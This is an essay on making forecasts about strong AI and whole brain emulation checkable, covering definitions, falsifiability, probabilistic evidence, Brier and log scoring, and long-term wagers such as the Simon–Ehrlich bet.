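# Dated milestones and bets on AI and brain reverse-engineering: how timeline claims can be made and tested

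## What is being predicted, and what makes a prediction checkable

For about seventy years people have predicted that machines will match human intelligence. Some have added that this will come from scientists explaining the human brain or engineers copying it. Many of these predictions give no date. Others give a date but don't specify what would have to happen by then. A smaller number give a date, a probability and a rule for deciding who was right, and a few people have bet money on theirs.

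### Three claims

One claim is that there will be strong AI, meaning a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a human. Most current writing calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people disagree about what the term covers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. Under one of them, a system must do most economically valuable work at human level or better. Under another, it must match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society, which must be as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The review's summary defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform humans at every task, while its chapter on definitions uses the same term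 for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human.

A different claim is that scientists will reverse-engineer the brain, meaning they will work out how it functions well enough to reproduce that function in a machine. In February 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering listed this among its 14 grand challenges for the century. *Reverse-engineer the brain* (Modha, 2008) reproduces the academy's description, which offers the prospect of smarter computers, better drug testing and implants that stand in for damaged tissue. The description gives no date and no test for whether the job is finished. NIH's *BRAIN 2025* is about as open-ended. In it, the scientists who planned the US government's BRAIN Initiative wrote that they could envision a comprehensive understanding of the brain in action, from molecules to behaviour.

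Predictions of whole brain emulation claim that engineers will copy a particular brain in software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning one brain in detail, then building a model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

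It is easy to slide from a claim about reverse-engineering the brain to one about human-level AI. *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), a blog post from the week of the academy's announcement, starts with the academy's challenge, moves to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and ends by calling the two tasks "one and the same research program". The academy's text makes a similar link. It compares the pioneers of AI to aeronautical engineers who learned little from birds, and suggests that the secrets of living brains may be the best guide to building artificial ones. The comparison supports that suggestion poorly, because those engineers succeeded in building aircraft that fly.

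### How the claims come apart

Strong AI could arrive while neuroscience is still unfinished. Today's AI systems do not use brain maps, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet from the project that Zanichelli and colleagues worked on, calls their design fundamentally different despite the shared vocabulary. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects probability estimates from the public, mostly expect AI to come first. As of October 2025, 434 forecasters on the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1.3% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Strong AI might speed up neuroscience afterwards, but forecasters on a question by Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) gave only a 1% chance that human mind uploading would have happened by five years after AGI.

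The expected dates are also far apart. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) stood at November 2073 in October 2025, while Sarma and colleagues put the site's estimate for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, has given 2064 as his median year for emulation technology, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* These dates don't settle which will come first, and the Metaculus emulation date comes from 173 self-selected people. But they do show that forecasters who have to give a number treat emulation and AGI as different things.

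Emulation might not need much understanding of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes. Why a piece of cortex has its particular organisation is a logically separate question. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) similarly describes copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The roadmap adds, however, that researchers would need some functional understanding to know which data matter and to test the result.

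Researchers could also come to understand the brain before anyone builds an intelligent machine. Sandberg and Bostrom describe models that would capture the function of every brain system and explain how intelligence arises from simple parts, but might not exhibit intelligence themselves. Such a theory would not contain any particular person's memories.

Predictions of brain emulation and strong AI are not fully separate. A good enough emulation of a human brain would have that human's intellect, so it would count as strong AI, at least under definitions based only on ability. Metaculus counts it as one route to human-level digital intelligence for this reason. Cruder or more expensive emulations would not necessarily qualify. The roadmap's "functional brain emulation" only has to produce basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep. And 41 Metaculus forecasters put the cost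 of one subjective hour of the first emulated human brain at $7,620 (range $138 to $381,000), a price at which it would replace few workers.

Mapping a brain is different from emulating or explaining it. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (2026) that Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and partners had mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Such a map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. It records which neuron touches which and how often, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it (Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, 2026).

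### From a vague sentence to a checkable one

A checkable version of the claim "machines will one day think like us" needs five parts: an event, a date, a probability, a source of data and a judge.

The speaker should first specify the event, because "think like us" could refer to any of the three claims. Suppose the speaker means strong AI and says: *a single AI system will do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.* This rules out a fly emulation, a chess program or a bundle of specialised programs. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* also requires a single system. But the wording doesn't specify the stage. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and from measurable effects on society. They note that a researcher who predicts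 AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. So the speaker should add that the system has *publicly shown* its ability. The choice of event can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A milestone is a stated achievement that an outsider can confirm did or did not happen by a given date. Sandberg and Bostrom list levels of achievement for brain emulation. The lowest are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, which they call important milestones but not yet emulations. The next levels are an emulation with basic brain activity, one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and one that resembles a particular brain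 more than any other. They set aside the highest levels, which include conscious experience and personal identity, as poorly understood and hard to test.

The prediction also needs a date, here *by 31 December 2035*. Without one, its defenders can always reply that the event has not happened yet. Many current statements allow that reply. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", likely a few decades away. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 emulation report finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, so the deadline depends on the reader's age. *Grand Challenges for Global Brain Sciences*, which came out of a 2016 meeting, is easier to check because it picks three challenges that the world could solve "in the next decade",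 which means by 2026. A date also needs a rule about which moment counts. Metaculus uses the first public description of the system, even if the judges accept it only later.

The third part is the probability, *with a chance of 70%*. Without it, "I expect this by 2035" can mean almost certain or only slightly more likely than not, and the speaker can choose which after the result is known. A stated probability lets a grader distinguish this forecast from one made at 95%, and score both.

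The fourth part of a checkable prediction is its source of data. No one can watch a machine practise every profession, so the speaker has to pick a measurable proxy, such as a set of practical exams for 50 occupations, fixed in advance, with results reported by an independent testing body. This rules out company demonstration videos and favourable benchmarks chosen afterwards. Metaculus is more lenient because it accepts a "confident credible statement by its developers" as well as a direct demonstration, and developers with a product to sell have an incentive to sound confident.

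A proxy can be met without the target being met. For example, a machine could pass the exams and still be unable to do a job. Sarma and colleagues expect the narrow targets on forecasting sites to produce earlier dates than the broader definitions used in surveys, because narrower targets are easier to reach. In April 2026, the price on Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that the system which satisfies Metaculus's rules will not deserve the name AGI. The figure is weak evidence about AI, because only seven traders had taken part and the market's author will decide the outcome by whether he feels comfortable using the word, but it is reasonable to worry that a system could satisfy the rules without being AGI.

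Finally, a prediction needs a judge so that the speaker doesn't mark his own work. If people disagree about a system, Metaculus's question author chooses two AI experts in good faith, and the three decide by majority vote. This rule offers modest protection, since the author has one vote and picks the other two voters. A speaker who wanted to persuade doubters would let them choose a judge as well.

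With all five parts in place, the prediction is clumsier than the original and claims much less. It might read: *There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2035 a single AI system will have publicly matched the median working professional on exams for at least 40 of 50 listed occupations, according to an independent testing body. Supporters and doubters will jointly choose a panel to settle disputes.*

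Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide such a case, including who judges and on what data. Small differences in them can reverse a verdict. Zanichelli and colleagues require more than 90% of an animal's neurons before they call a recording of brain activity "whole-brain". *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the post that announced the project's results, requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A recording of 92% of neurons would therefore count as whole-brain under the first definition but not the second. No experiment has met either standard; the best recordings, in larval zebrafish, cover roughly 80% of the brain.

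Of the five parts, the academy's 2008 challenge has only a loosely defined event. Kurzweil's forecast, as the blog post relays it, has an event and a date, and his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor added rules and judges. The start-up Eon Systems also gave an event and a date. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Whether it has succeeded will depend largely on how "emulate" is defined, since Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions, from the accuracy of the wiring to the treatment of chemical signals.

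People use several methods to hold forecasters to claims like these. In later grading, someone collects old predictions and compares them with what happened. In a wager, two people stake money on opposite outcomes. With a prize, a sponsor promises money to whoever first reaches a stated goal. In a tournament, organisers ask many forecasters the same questions and rank them by accuracy. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability.

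### What people stake on the dates

Such claims attract research money. A year after the academy published its list, Roysam, Shain and Ascoli (2009) wrote in *The Central Role of Neuroinformatics* that it had in effect set the stage for the next round of major scientific initiatives. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. Estimates of time and cost can also change quickly. Asimov Press's essayist recalls that a 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated up to 17 years for a mouse connectome, with $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. He now thinks the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million. A funder would probably reject the project on the older estimate but might support it on the newer one. The newer estimate is hard to test, however, because it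 depends on somebody paying for the work, so the absence of a mouse map in 2031 would not by itself refute it.

Governments need to know which event a predicted date refers to. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to what systems can do, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely used. They think labour and education policy can follow economic effects, which leave more time to observe. They also cite 2024 wargames in which participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

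Individuals stake years of their careers on these predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they hope their report will attract more. Whether "a few decades" means twenty years or sixty matters a lot to a student considering joining the field.

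## Why "eventually" cannot be refuted, and what a date and a probability add

Suppose someone says that people will eventually build strong AI. A laboratory could prove the claim true by building it next year, but if nobody has built it by 2100, that would not refute the claim, because someone could still build it later.

### "Eventually" and "never"

Karl Popper (1959) gave the general reason in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. He called statements such as "there are white ravens" strictly existential, because they assert that something exists without specifying where or when. Finding one white raven would prove the statement true, but no observation could prove it false, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future. Popper therefore classed such statements as "metaphysical",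 though not meaningless. He did not think that being verifiable made them scientific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he objected to verifiability as a test because it would count "unicorns exist" as scientific.

"There is a time at which X is achieved" has the same form as Popper's examples, except that the search runs through time. A prediction about human engineers is a little narrower, since it concerns one species on one planet. It would be false if humanity died out first, but then no one would be left to observe that it was false. While people remain, no finite wait contradicts it.

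"Machines will never do X" denies that they eventually will. Popper noted that the denial of an existential statement is a universal one, and that scientists can write natural laws in this form ("There is no perpetual motion machine"). One success refutes such a statement, but no number of failures proves it. The claim that no program would ever outplay the best human at chess had proved false by 1997, whereas the claim that some program eventually would could never have been refuted. By Popper's standard, then, "never" is a more scientific claim than "eventually", though that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

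A date changes the position of both sides.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| X will happen eventually | A success at any time | Nothing |
| X will never happen | Nothing | A success at any time |
| X will happen by the end of 2035 | A success by then | No success by then |
| X will not happen by the end of 2035 | No success by then | A success by then |

With the date in place, we will know which side is right by 31 December 2035 at the latest, but only about whether success comes by then. A success would also refute "never", so a sceptic who loses has to give up that view too. A believer who loses can still hold that success will come eventually.

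In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), John Watkins uses the search for a mermaid to show why boundaries matter. If she is somewhere in a region that he can search completely, he is certain to find her. If he can search only a random tenth of the region, his chance is 0.1, and it approaches zero as the region grows. The same is true of time. Someone who is sure that X will happen within 20 years, and thinks every year equally likely, should give it a 50% chance of happening in the next ten. With a window of 100 years, that chance falls to 10%, and with a window of 1,000 years, to 1%. With no window at all, a decade without X does not count against the claim.

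Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, write that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and unambiguously evaluable to be of value. As a good example, they cite a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other AI forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, for which no such rating exists, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be why they did badly. They may be right, but a precise target only makes a forecast checkable, and the chess forecast also had thirty years of fairly regular progress to extrapolate from.

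### What can be said for a claim without a date

An unfalsifiable claim may be true. Popper's example is the claim that hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, exists. The periodic system implied that it did, but every attempt to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Popper added in a later footnote that an existential statement is unfalsifiable only in isolation, and that including it in a wider theory may make the whole easier to test. For AI, such a theory would explain how machines become intelligent and predict what people should see along the way.

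An undated claim can also have a good argument behind it. The usual one is that the brain is a physical system, that people can in principle reproduce what a physical system does, and that human-level machine intelligence is therefore possible. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to reject "never", but "eventually" also requires that people keep trying for long enough and that the job be within their means. The argument gives no indication of when this would happen.

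The first premise of that argument is hard to test. In a follow-up paper, *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958), Watkins discussed the doctrine that every mental event has a corresponding physical event in the organism. Banno (2020) quotes the passage in an online forum thread and concludes that physicalism (the view that everything is physical) is metaphysical by Watkins's standard. If neuroscientists fail to find the physical event behind some thought, a defender can always reply that they haven't found it yet.

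Watkins thought such doctrines could still be useful, because an untestable belief can direct research. He compared them to the claim that a house is haunted, which strange noises may support but a quiet night can't refute. Two examples are "every event has a cause" and "every substance has a solvent". No observation contradicts the second, since a chemist may find the solvent tomorrow. But the doctrine contradicts the hypothesis that gold is insoluble, so a chemist who believes the doctrine won't accept that hypothesis and will keep looking for a solvent.

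He also described a man who repeatedly fails to find a cure for a disease. If the man gives up, he has in effect tested and refuted the hypothesis that a cure exists "which is discoverable after, say, three years' hard research". If he never gives up, his belief has become an article of faith. Watkins thought that such stubbornness sometimes does more for science than sensible resignation. That seems right, and it is a good defence of a researcher who spends a career on brain emulation, though a weaker one of a funder who has to choose between several equally stubborn researchers.

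Watkins held that people can judge between untestable doctrines by criticising and weighing them, much as they assess a man's character rather than the legality of his acts. In the forum discussion of the paper, a participant named fdrake called this a cop-out because it gives no general account of how the weighing works. The complaint is fair, and a date and a probability supply such an account for at least part of what believers and sceptics disagree about.

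### Ways out after the deadline

A deadline does not force anyone to admit a mistake. Popper accepted that a determined defender can save any theory, and he listed the main methods: add a special assumption, change a definition, distrust the observer, or doubt the theorist's ability. He quoted the chemist Joseph Black's posthumously published lectures of 1803: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." Popper thought logic could not rule out these defenses, so scientists have to decide not to use them.

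The easiest way to avoid admitting that a forecast was wrong is to redefine the event. A believer whose deadline is near may start calling a good chatbot AGI, and a sceptic whose "never" has just failed may say that the task didn't need intelligence after all. Popper allowed people to change explicit definitions if they treated the result as a new theory and examined it afresh, but he ruled out quiet changes in how they used a word. Under the same rule, a judge marks a forecast by its original wording, whatever either side now means by it.

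Forecasters can also blame a missed deadline on a lack of funding. Sometimes they are right, and a project that received no money is poor evidence about what money could have done. Popper's rule was to accept an extra assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. Saying after the deadline that a bigger budget would have been enough doesn't meet that rule. A forecast made beforehand, such as "We will map a mouse brain within five years of receiving $100 million", does meet it, because the forecast can be proved wrong if someone provides the money. Popper thought scientists could disregard promises of derivations that theorists would discover in future, and the reply that a missing breakthrough is on its way is much the same kind of promise.

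Forecasters should revise a date when they learn something new, but the new date is a new forecast, and the old one should stay on the record as a miss. If only the latest date counts, someone can promise success "in twenty years" every ten years for ever, and the series is no easier to refute than "eventually". A sceptic who says "not in the next twenty years" each decade has the same advantage until success comes, and should then be marked wrong for that forecast.

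### What one outcome does to a probability

A date makes a forecast refutable, but adding a probability seems to undo that. If a forecaster gives strong AI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and it doesn't arrive, the forecaster can point to the other 30%. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

The excuse "I did allow for 30%" gets weaker as forecasts accumulate. This follows from the law of large numbers, which Popper discussed. The frequencies of chance events vary widely in short runs and settle in long ones. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten independent events, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen. With 100 such events, the chance that 50 or fewer will happen is below one in ten thousand, so having allowed for 30% would hardly explain such a result.

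People often use the same number as a degree of belief and as a frequency of events. Popper criticised the economist John Maynard Keynes for doing this, and saw no reason why the two should be equal. A forecaster's confidence need not match how often they are right. Many people's 70% claims do not come true about 70% of the time, so we have to check each forecaster's record. For AGI there is hardly any record to check, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

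Evidence also builds up while people wait for a single event. Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 10% chance each year, as long as it hasn't yet happened, and another gives it 1%. If ten years pass without the event, the first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.349, and the second gave it 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.904. These probabilities are called likelihoods, and their ratio, about 2.6 to 1, is the strength of the evidence for the second forecaster over the first.

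A ratio of 2.6 is useful but modest evidence. An onlooker who began by thinking the two equally credible should now give the second about 72%. One who began at four to one in favour of the first should still favour it, at about 61%. Each further empty year multiplies the ratio by 1.1, so it takes 25 empty years in total to pass 10 to 1.

An arrival is much stronger evidence than a year without one. If the event happens in year three, the ratio is about 8 to 1 for the first forecaster. But if it happens in year 26 or later, the whole record, including the arrival, favours the forecaster who said 1%.

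By the same arithmetic, years without the event add little support for "never". A forecaster who gives the event no chance assigns a probability of 1 to ten years without it, and one who gives it a 1% chance each year assigns 0.904, so the ratio is only 1.1. It would take about 230 years without the event for the ratio to reach 10 to 1.

Philosophers have disputed whether a failed search counts against an existential claim. Under Carl Hempel's theory of confirmation, a report on some objects, none of them a non-black raven, counts against the claim that a non-black raven exists, though it doesn't refute it. Watkins found this outrageous because a report on a white swan and a black shoe would count as much as a report on ravens. Hempel (1958) replied in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* that Watkins had misconstrued the observation statements. For forecasts, probabilities offer a fairly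 clear answer. The more likely a view made the event in a given year, the more a year without the event counts against that view. If a forecast says only "eventually", without probabilities for particular years, no such year counts against it.

Forecasters should also update their probabilities as years pass without the event. Suppose the 70% forecast for 2035 was spread evenly over ten years, at 7% a year, with the remaining 30% for later or never. After five years without the event, 35 of the original 100 percentage points have been ruled out. Of the 65 left, 35 fall before the deadline, so the forecast should now be about 54%. A forecaster who still says 70% has become more optimistic about the remaining years and should explain why. A new scanning method, for example, could be a good reason. If most of the 70% was in the last two years from the beginning, the forecast should hardly have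 changed, but then the first eight years could do little to test it.

### Milestones along the way

A forecast about 2060 can go untested for most of a career, but intermediate milestones allow part of it to be tested sooner. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on such milestones and give two examples of events that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

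Suppose a believer and a sceptic disagree about five milestones due within five years. The believer gives each a 70% chance and the sceptic gives each 30%. If the first one fails, the sceptic gave that result a probability of 0.7 and the believer gave it 0.3, so the evidence favours the sceptic by 2.3 to 1. If all five fail and they are independent, the ratios multiply to about 69 to 1, which would be much stronger evidence than the ten years of waiting provided in the earlier example. If three fail and two succeed, the ratio is 2.3 to 1, the same as after one failure.

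However, milestones are rarely independent. Some depend directly on others: a database built from a complete brain scan can't exist without the scan, so once the scan has failed to appear, the missing database adds no evidence. Others share a cause. One chip shortage can delay progress on five different exams, or one new model can pass all of them in the same month. If the five milestones always succeed or fail together, they count as one, and the ratio is 2.3 rather than 69. For most real sets, the ratio will be somewhere in between.

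The way to handle this is to ask each side, at each step, how likely the next milestone is given the results so far. After the first failure, the believer might lower their probability for the second milestone from 70% to 40%, and the sceptic from 30% to 20%. The sceptic then gives a second failure a probability of 0.8 and the believer gives it 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.3.

The two sides also have to disagree about how likely a milestone is. A sceptic about human brain emulation may expect engineers to map a fly's brain, in which case their success wouldn't favour the believer's view over the sceptic's. It helps if both sides write down their probabilities beforehand, because afterwards each will be tempted to remember having expected whatever happened. A believer can also be wrong about every milestone and still be right about the endpoint, if machines get there by a route that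 nobody listed.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is the best score and 1 is the worst, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is also zero, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

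Suppose two people forecast strong AI by a certain date, one at 60% and the other at 99%, and it doesn't arrive.

| Forecast | Brier score if it fails | Log score if it fails | Brier score if it comes true | Log score if it comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.92 | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

Under the Brier score the confident forecaster does nearly three times as badly as the cautious one, and under the log score five times as badly. The two scores differ more as forecasts approach certainty. A failed forecast of 99.8%, such as one about emulating a worm, gets a Brier score of 0.996, barely worse than a failed forecast of 99%, but its log score falls to −6.2. At 100% the Brier score is 1 and the log score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Some people consider this a fault in the log score, while others consider it a fair penalty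 for claiming certainty and being wrong.

Comparing two forecasters' log scores also compares their likelihoods. In the earlier example, the forecasters who gave 10% and 1% a year assigned probabilities of 0.349 and 0.904 to ten years without the event, so their log scores are −1.05 and −0.10. The difference, 0.95, is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 2.6. Adding these differences over a series of forecasts is therefore equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios, as long as each forecast takes account of the results before it.

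Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*. By the forecaster's own lights, the outcome will be 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster controls only (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when *p* equals *q*, where the score is highest. A person who believes 60% but reports 99% to sound impressive should expect a Brier score of 0.39 instead of 0.24, and a log score of −1.85 instead of −0.67.

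This is why the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If it used the gap itself, someone who believed 60% would expect a score of 0.48 from reporting 60% and 0.40 from reporting 100%. Lower scores are better, so they would do best to claim certainty.

The proofs assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score. That assumption is weaker in a contest that gives a prize only to the winner, because an exaggerated forecast can have a better chance of coming first even though it scores worse on average. A pundit who gains attention from bold claims and loses nothing when they fail has little reason to care about either score.

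## What a wager adds, and how its terms work

A bet gives someone who makes a bold prediction something to lose. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) proposed that scientists should routinely bet on their disputes. He complained that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right, because publications, grants and tenure depend on what insiders think today. He wanted people to gain or lose credit depending on whether their claims held up, and to gain most when they had been right against the majority. Betting odds do roughly this, since whoever backs the unpopular side can win more than they stake.

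### The case for betting on science

A bet forces people to define what they disagree about. Hanson's oldest example dates from about 1651, when chemical physicians, whom the medical establishment kept from teaching in British schools, challenged their rivals. They proposed to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers or pleurisy, divide them by lot, have each side treat half, and count the funerals. Each side would deposit 300 florins. To set the terms, the challengers had to specify the patients, the method of dividing them and the outcome, which produced a design close to a randomised trial. Such a trial could have been run without the money, but the general quarrel about medicine had given nobody a reason to design one.

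A series of bets also leaves a record. From June 1988 the astrophysicist Piers Corbyn bet on the weather against the bookmaker William Hill, to publicise a theory that academic meteorologists ignored. According to Hanson, he made 25 bets a month for six months and won 80% of them, with an average return of more than 90% per bet. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. Even one in 200 seems enough to earn Corbyn a hearing, as Hanson wanted. His record doesn't show that the theory was right, because a bettor can also win by finding badly set odds.

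Hanson expected a stake only from people who insist that others agree with them, not from those who offer an idea as an interesting thought. If people had to bet on every idea they mentioned, they might become reluctant to suggest wild ideas, most of which are bad.

Some economists have since tried a version of Hanson's proposal. Marginal Revolution (2015) reported that a group at the Stockholm School of Economics had set up a market for betting on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, after one of them learned of Hanson's paper. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that only an experiment can show whether a hypothesis is true, and that most bettors will not have run one, so they add only opinions. Hanson's paper partly answers this objection with an imagined laboratory that spends $300,000 on measuring the mass of a neutrino, bets on its result before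 publishing, and makes $400,000 when the market price catches up. The bet pays for the experiment. But no laboratory can run an experiment that reveals the arrival date of strong AI, so the objection has more force there. Bets on that date mostly show what the bettors believe, and later which of them was right.

### Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet that became the model for such wagers. Ehrlich expected population growth to deplete the planet's resources and drive up their prices, while Simon expected human ingenuity to keep prices down. According to the environmental writer Donella Meadows, Simon told his opponents to pick any resource and any future date, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

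On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) shows that all five metals became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' review of *The Bet*, by the historian Paul Sabin.

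The terms reduced a quarrel about humanity's future to five published prices that neither man controlled, so nobody could dispute who had won. They were a weaker test of the two worldviews, because both men's theories were about the long run, and ten-year price changes depend heavily on politics and the business cycle. Our World in Data replayed the bet over each decade since 1900 and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than at the start. According to Econlib, Simon always admitted that he could lose.

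Suppose Simon's view implied that prices have no trend, giving him a 50% chance of winning, while Ehrlich's view implied an 80% chance that prices would rise, leaving Simon a 20% chance. Simon's victory would then favour his view by only 2.5 to 1. The longer record is better evidence, because Our World in Data finds that the prices have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. Its author sides with Simon for that reason.

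### Reading a probability from the stakes

Most bets pay a fixed sum, and then the stakes imply a probability. Suppose a bettor risks *a* to win *b*, and has a chance *p* of winning. The expected gain is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*,

which is zero when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is the implied probability, the bettor's own stake divided by the total of both stakes. Hanson imagined the meteorologist Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries called continental drift impossible, offering to bet on his theory at 1 to 4. He would risk $1 to win $4, and so would in effect be claiming at least a 20% chance that geologists would vindicate him. His critics would then have to take the bet or accept that "impossible" was an exaggeration. A market price works in the same way. Someone who pays $3.20 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains is risking $3.20 to win $6.80, which implies a 32% chance of rain.

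The odds of a bet give only an upper or lower limit on each bettor's estimate. If two people bet at odds that imply a 20% chance, one should think the chance is higher and the other lower. Their estimates could be 21% and 19%, or 99% and 1%. To find out more, an observer would need to know the worst odds each would accept, which bettors have good reason to hide from their opponents.

The Simon–Ehrlich bet implies no probability, because the payment varied with prices. It was fair if the expected change in the basket's price was zero. Simon took the riskier side. Prices can't fall below zero, so he could win at most $1,000, but his possible losses had no limit.

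### Terms for bets that run for years

A bet about strong AI or brain emulation may take decades to settle, and inflation can make the stakes trivial by then. At 3% annual inflation, $1,000 loses 45% of its purchasing power in 20 years. Bettors usually deal with this by indexing the payment to consumer prices. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a 20-year bet indexed this way between the economist Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky, who expects AI to have unprecedented economic effects. A 2026 bet on economic growth has the same adjustment.

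Indexing is enough if both people keep their money until the end. If they deposit it with someone, they also give up what it could have earned. At a return of 3.5% a year above inflation, money doubles in about 20 years. Someone who deposits $1,000 for a 20-year even bet, in an account that only keeps pace with inflation, would receive $2,000 in today's money for winning, but would have had about the same amount by investing the money instead, so even a person certain of winning would gain nothing. Hanson's solution was to let people bet with shares or other assets, and for very long questions he suggested a fund that holds a little of everything in the world. The winner then receives both stakes and everything they have earned, and the implied probability is again *a*/(*a* + *b*).

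The loser may also refuse to pay, or be unable to. Escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes, removes most of this risk, as the chemical physicians' deposits would have done. In Hanson's version, a bank takes in $10 and issues two tickets, one worth $10 if the event happens and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bank takes no risk, and the bank can earn interest on the $10 until then.

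A bettor may also die before the bet is settled. In 2005 John Tierney bet Matthew Simmons that oil would not average more than $200 a barrel in 2010. Simmons died before settlement, but according to Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010), Tierney and his partner in the bet, Julian Simon's widow Rita, were still expected to collect the $5,000. Bettors can name successors, or they can name a charity as the recipient, since charities often outlive people. But a bettor who cares little about the charity has less reason to bet carefully. Bettors can also use tickets that can be sold before settlement. Hanson pointed out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without expecting to live to ninety, because they can sell the bonds at any time.

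### Paying the pessimist first

Some beliefs are hard to bet on even with perfect escrow, because the winnings would be worthless. Hanson doubted that many people would bet on a nuclear war that ruins most of civilisation, or on new technology bringing so much wealth that money stops mattering, even if they expected it. Predictions about strong AI have both problems, since some believers expect it to kill everyone and others expect it to end scarcity.

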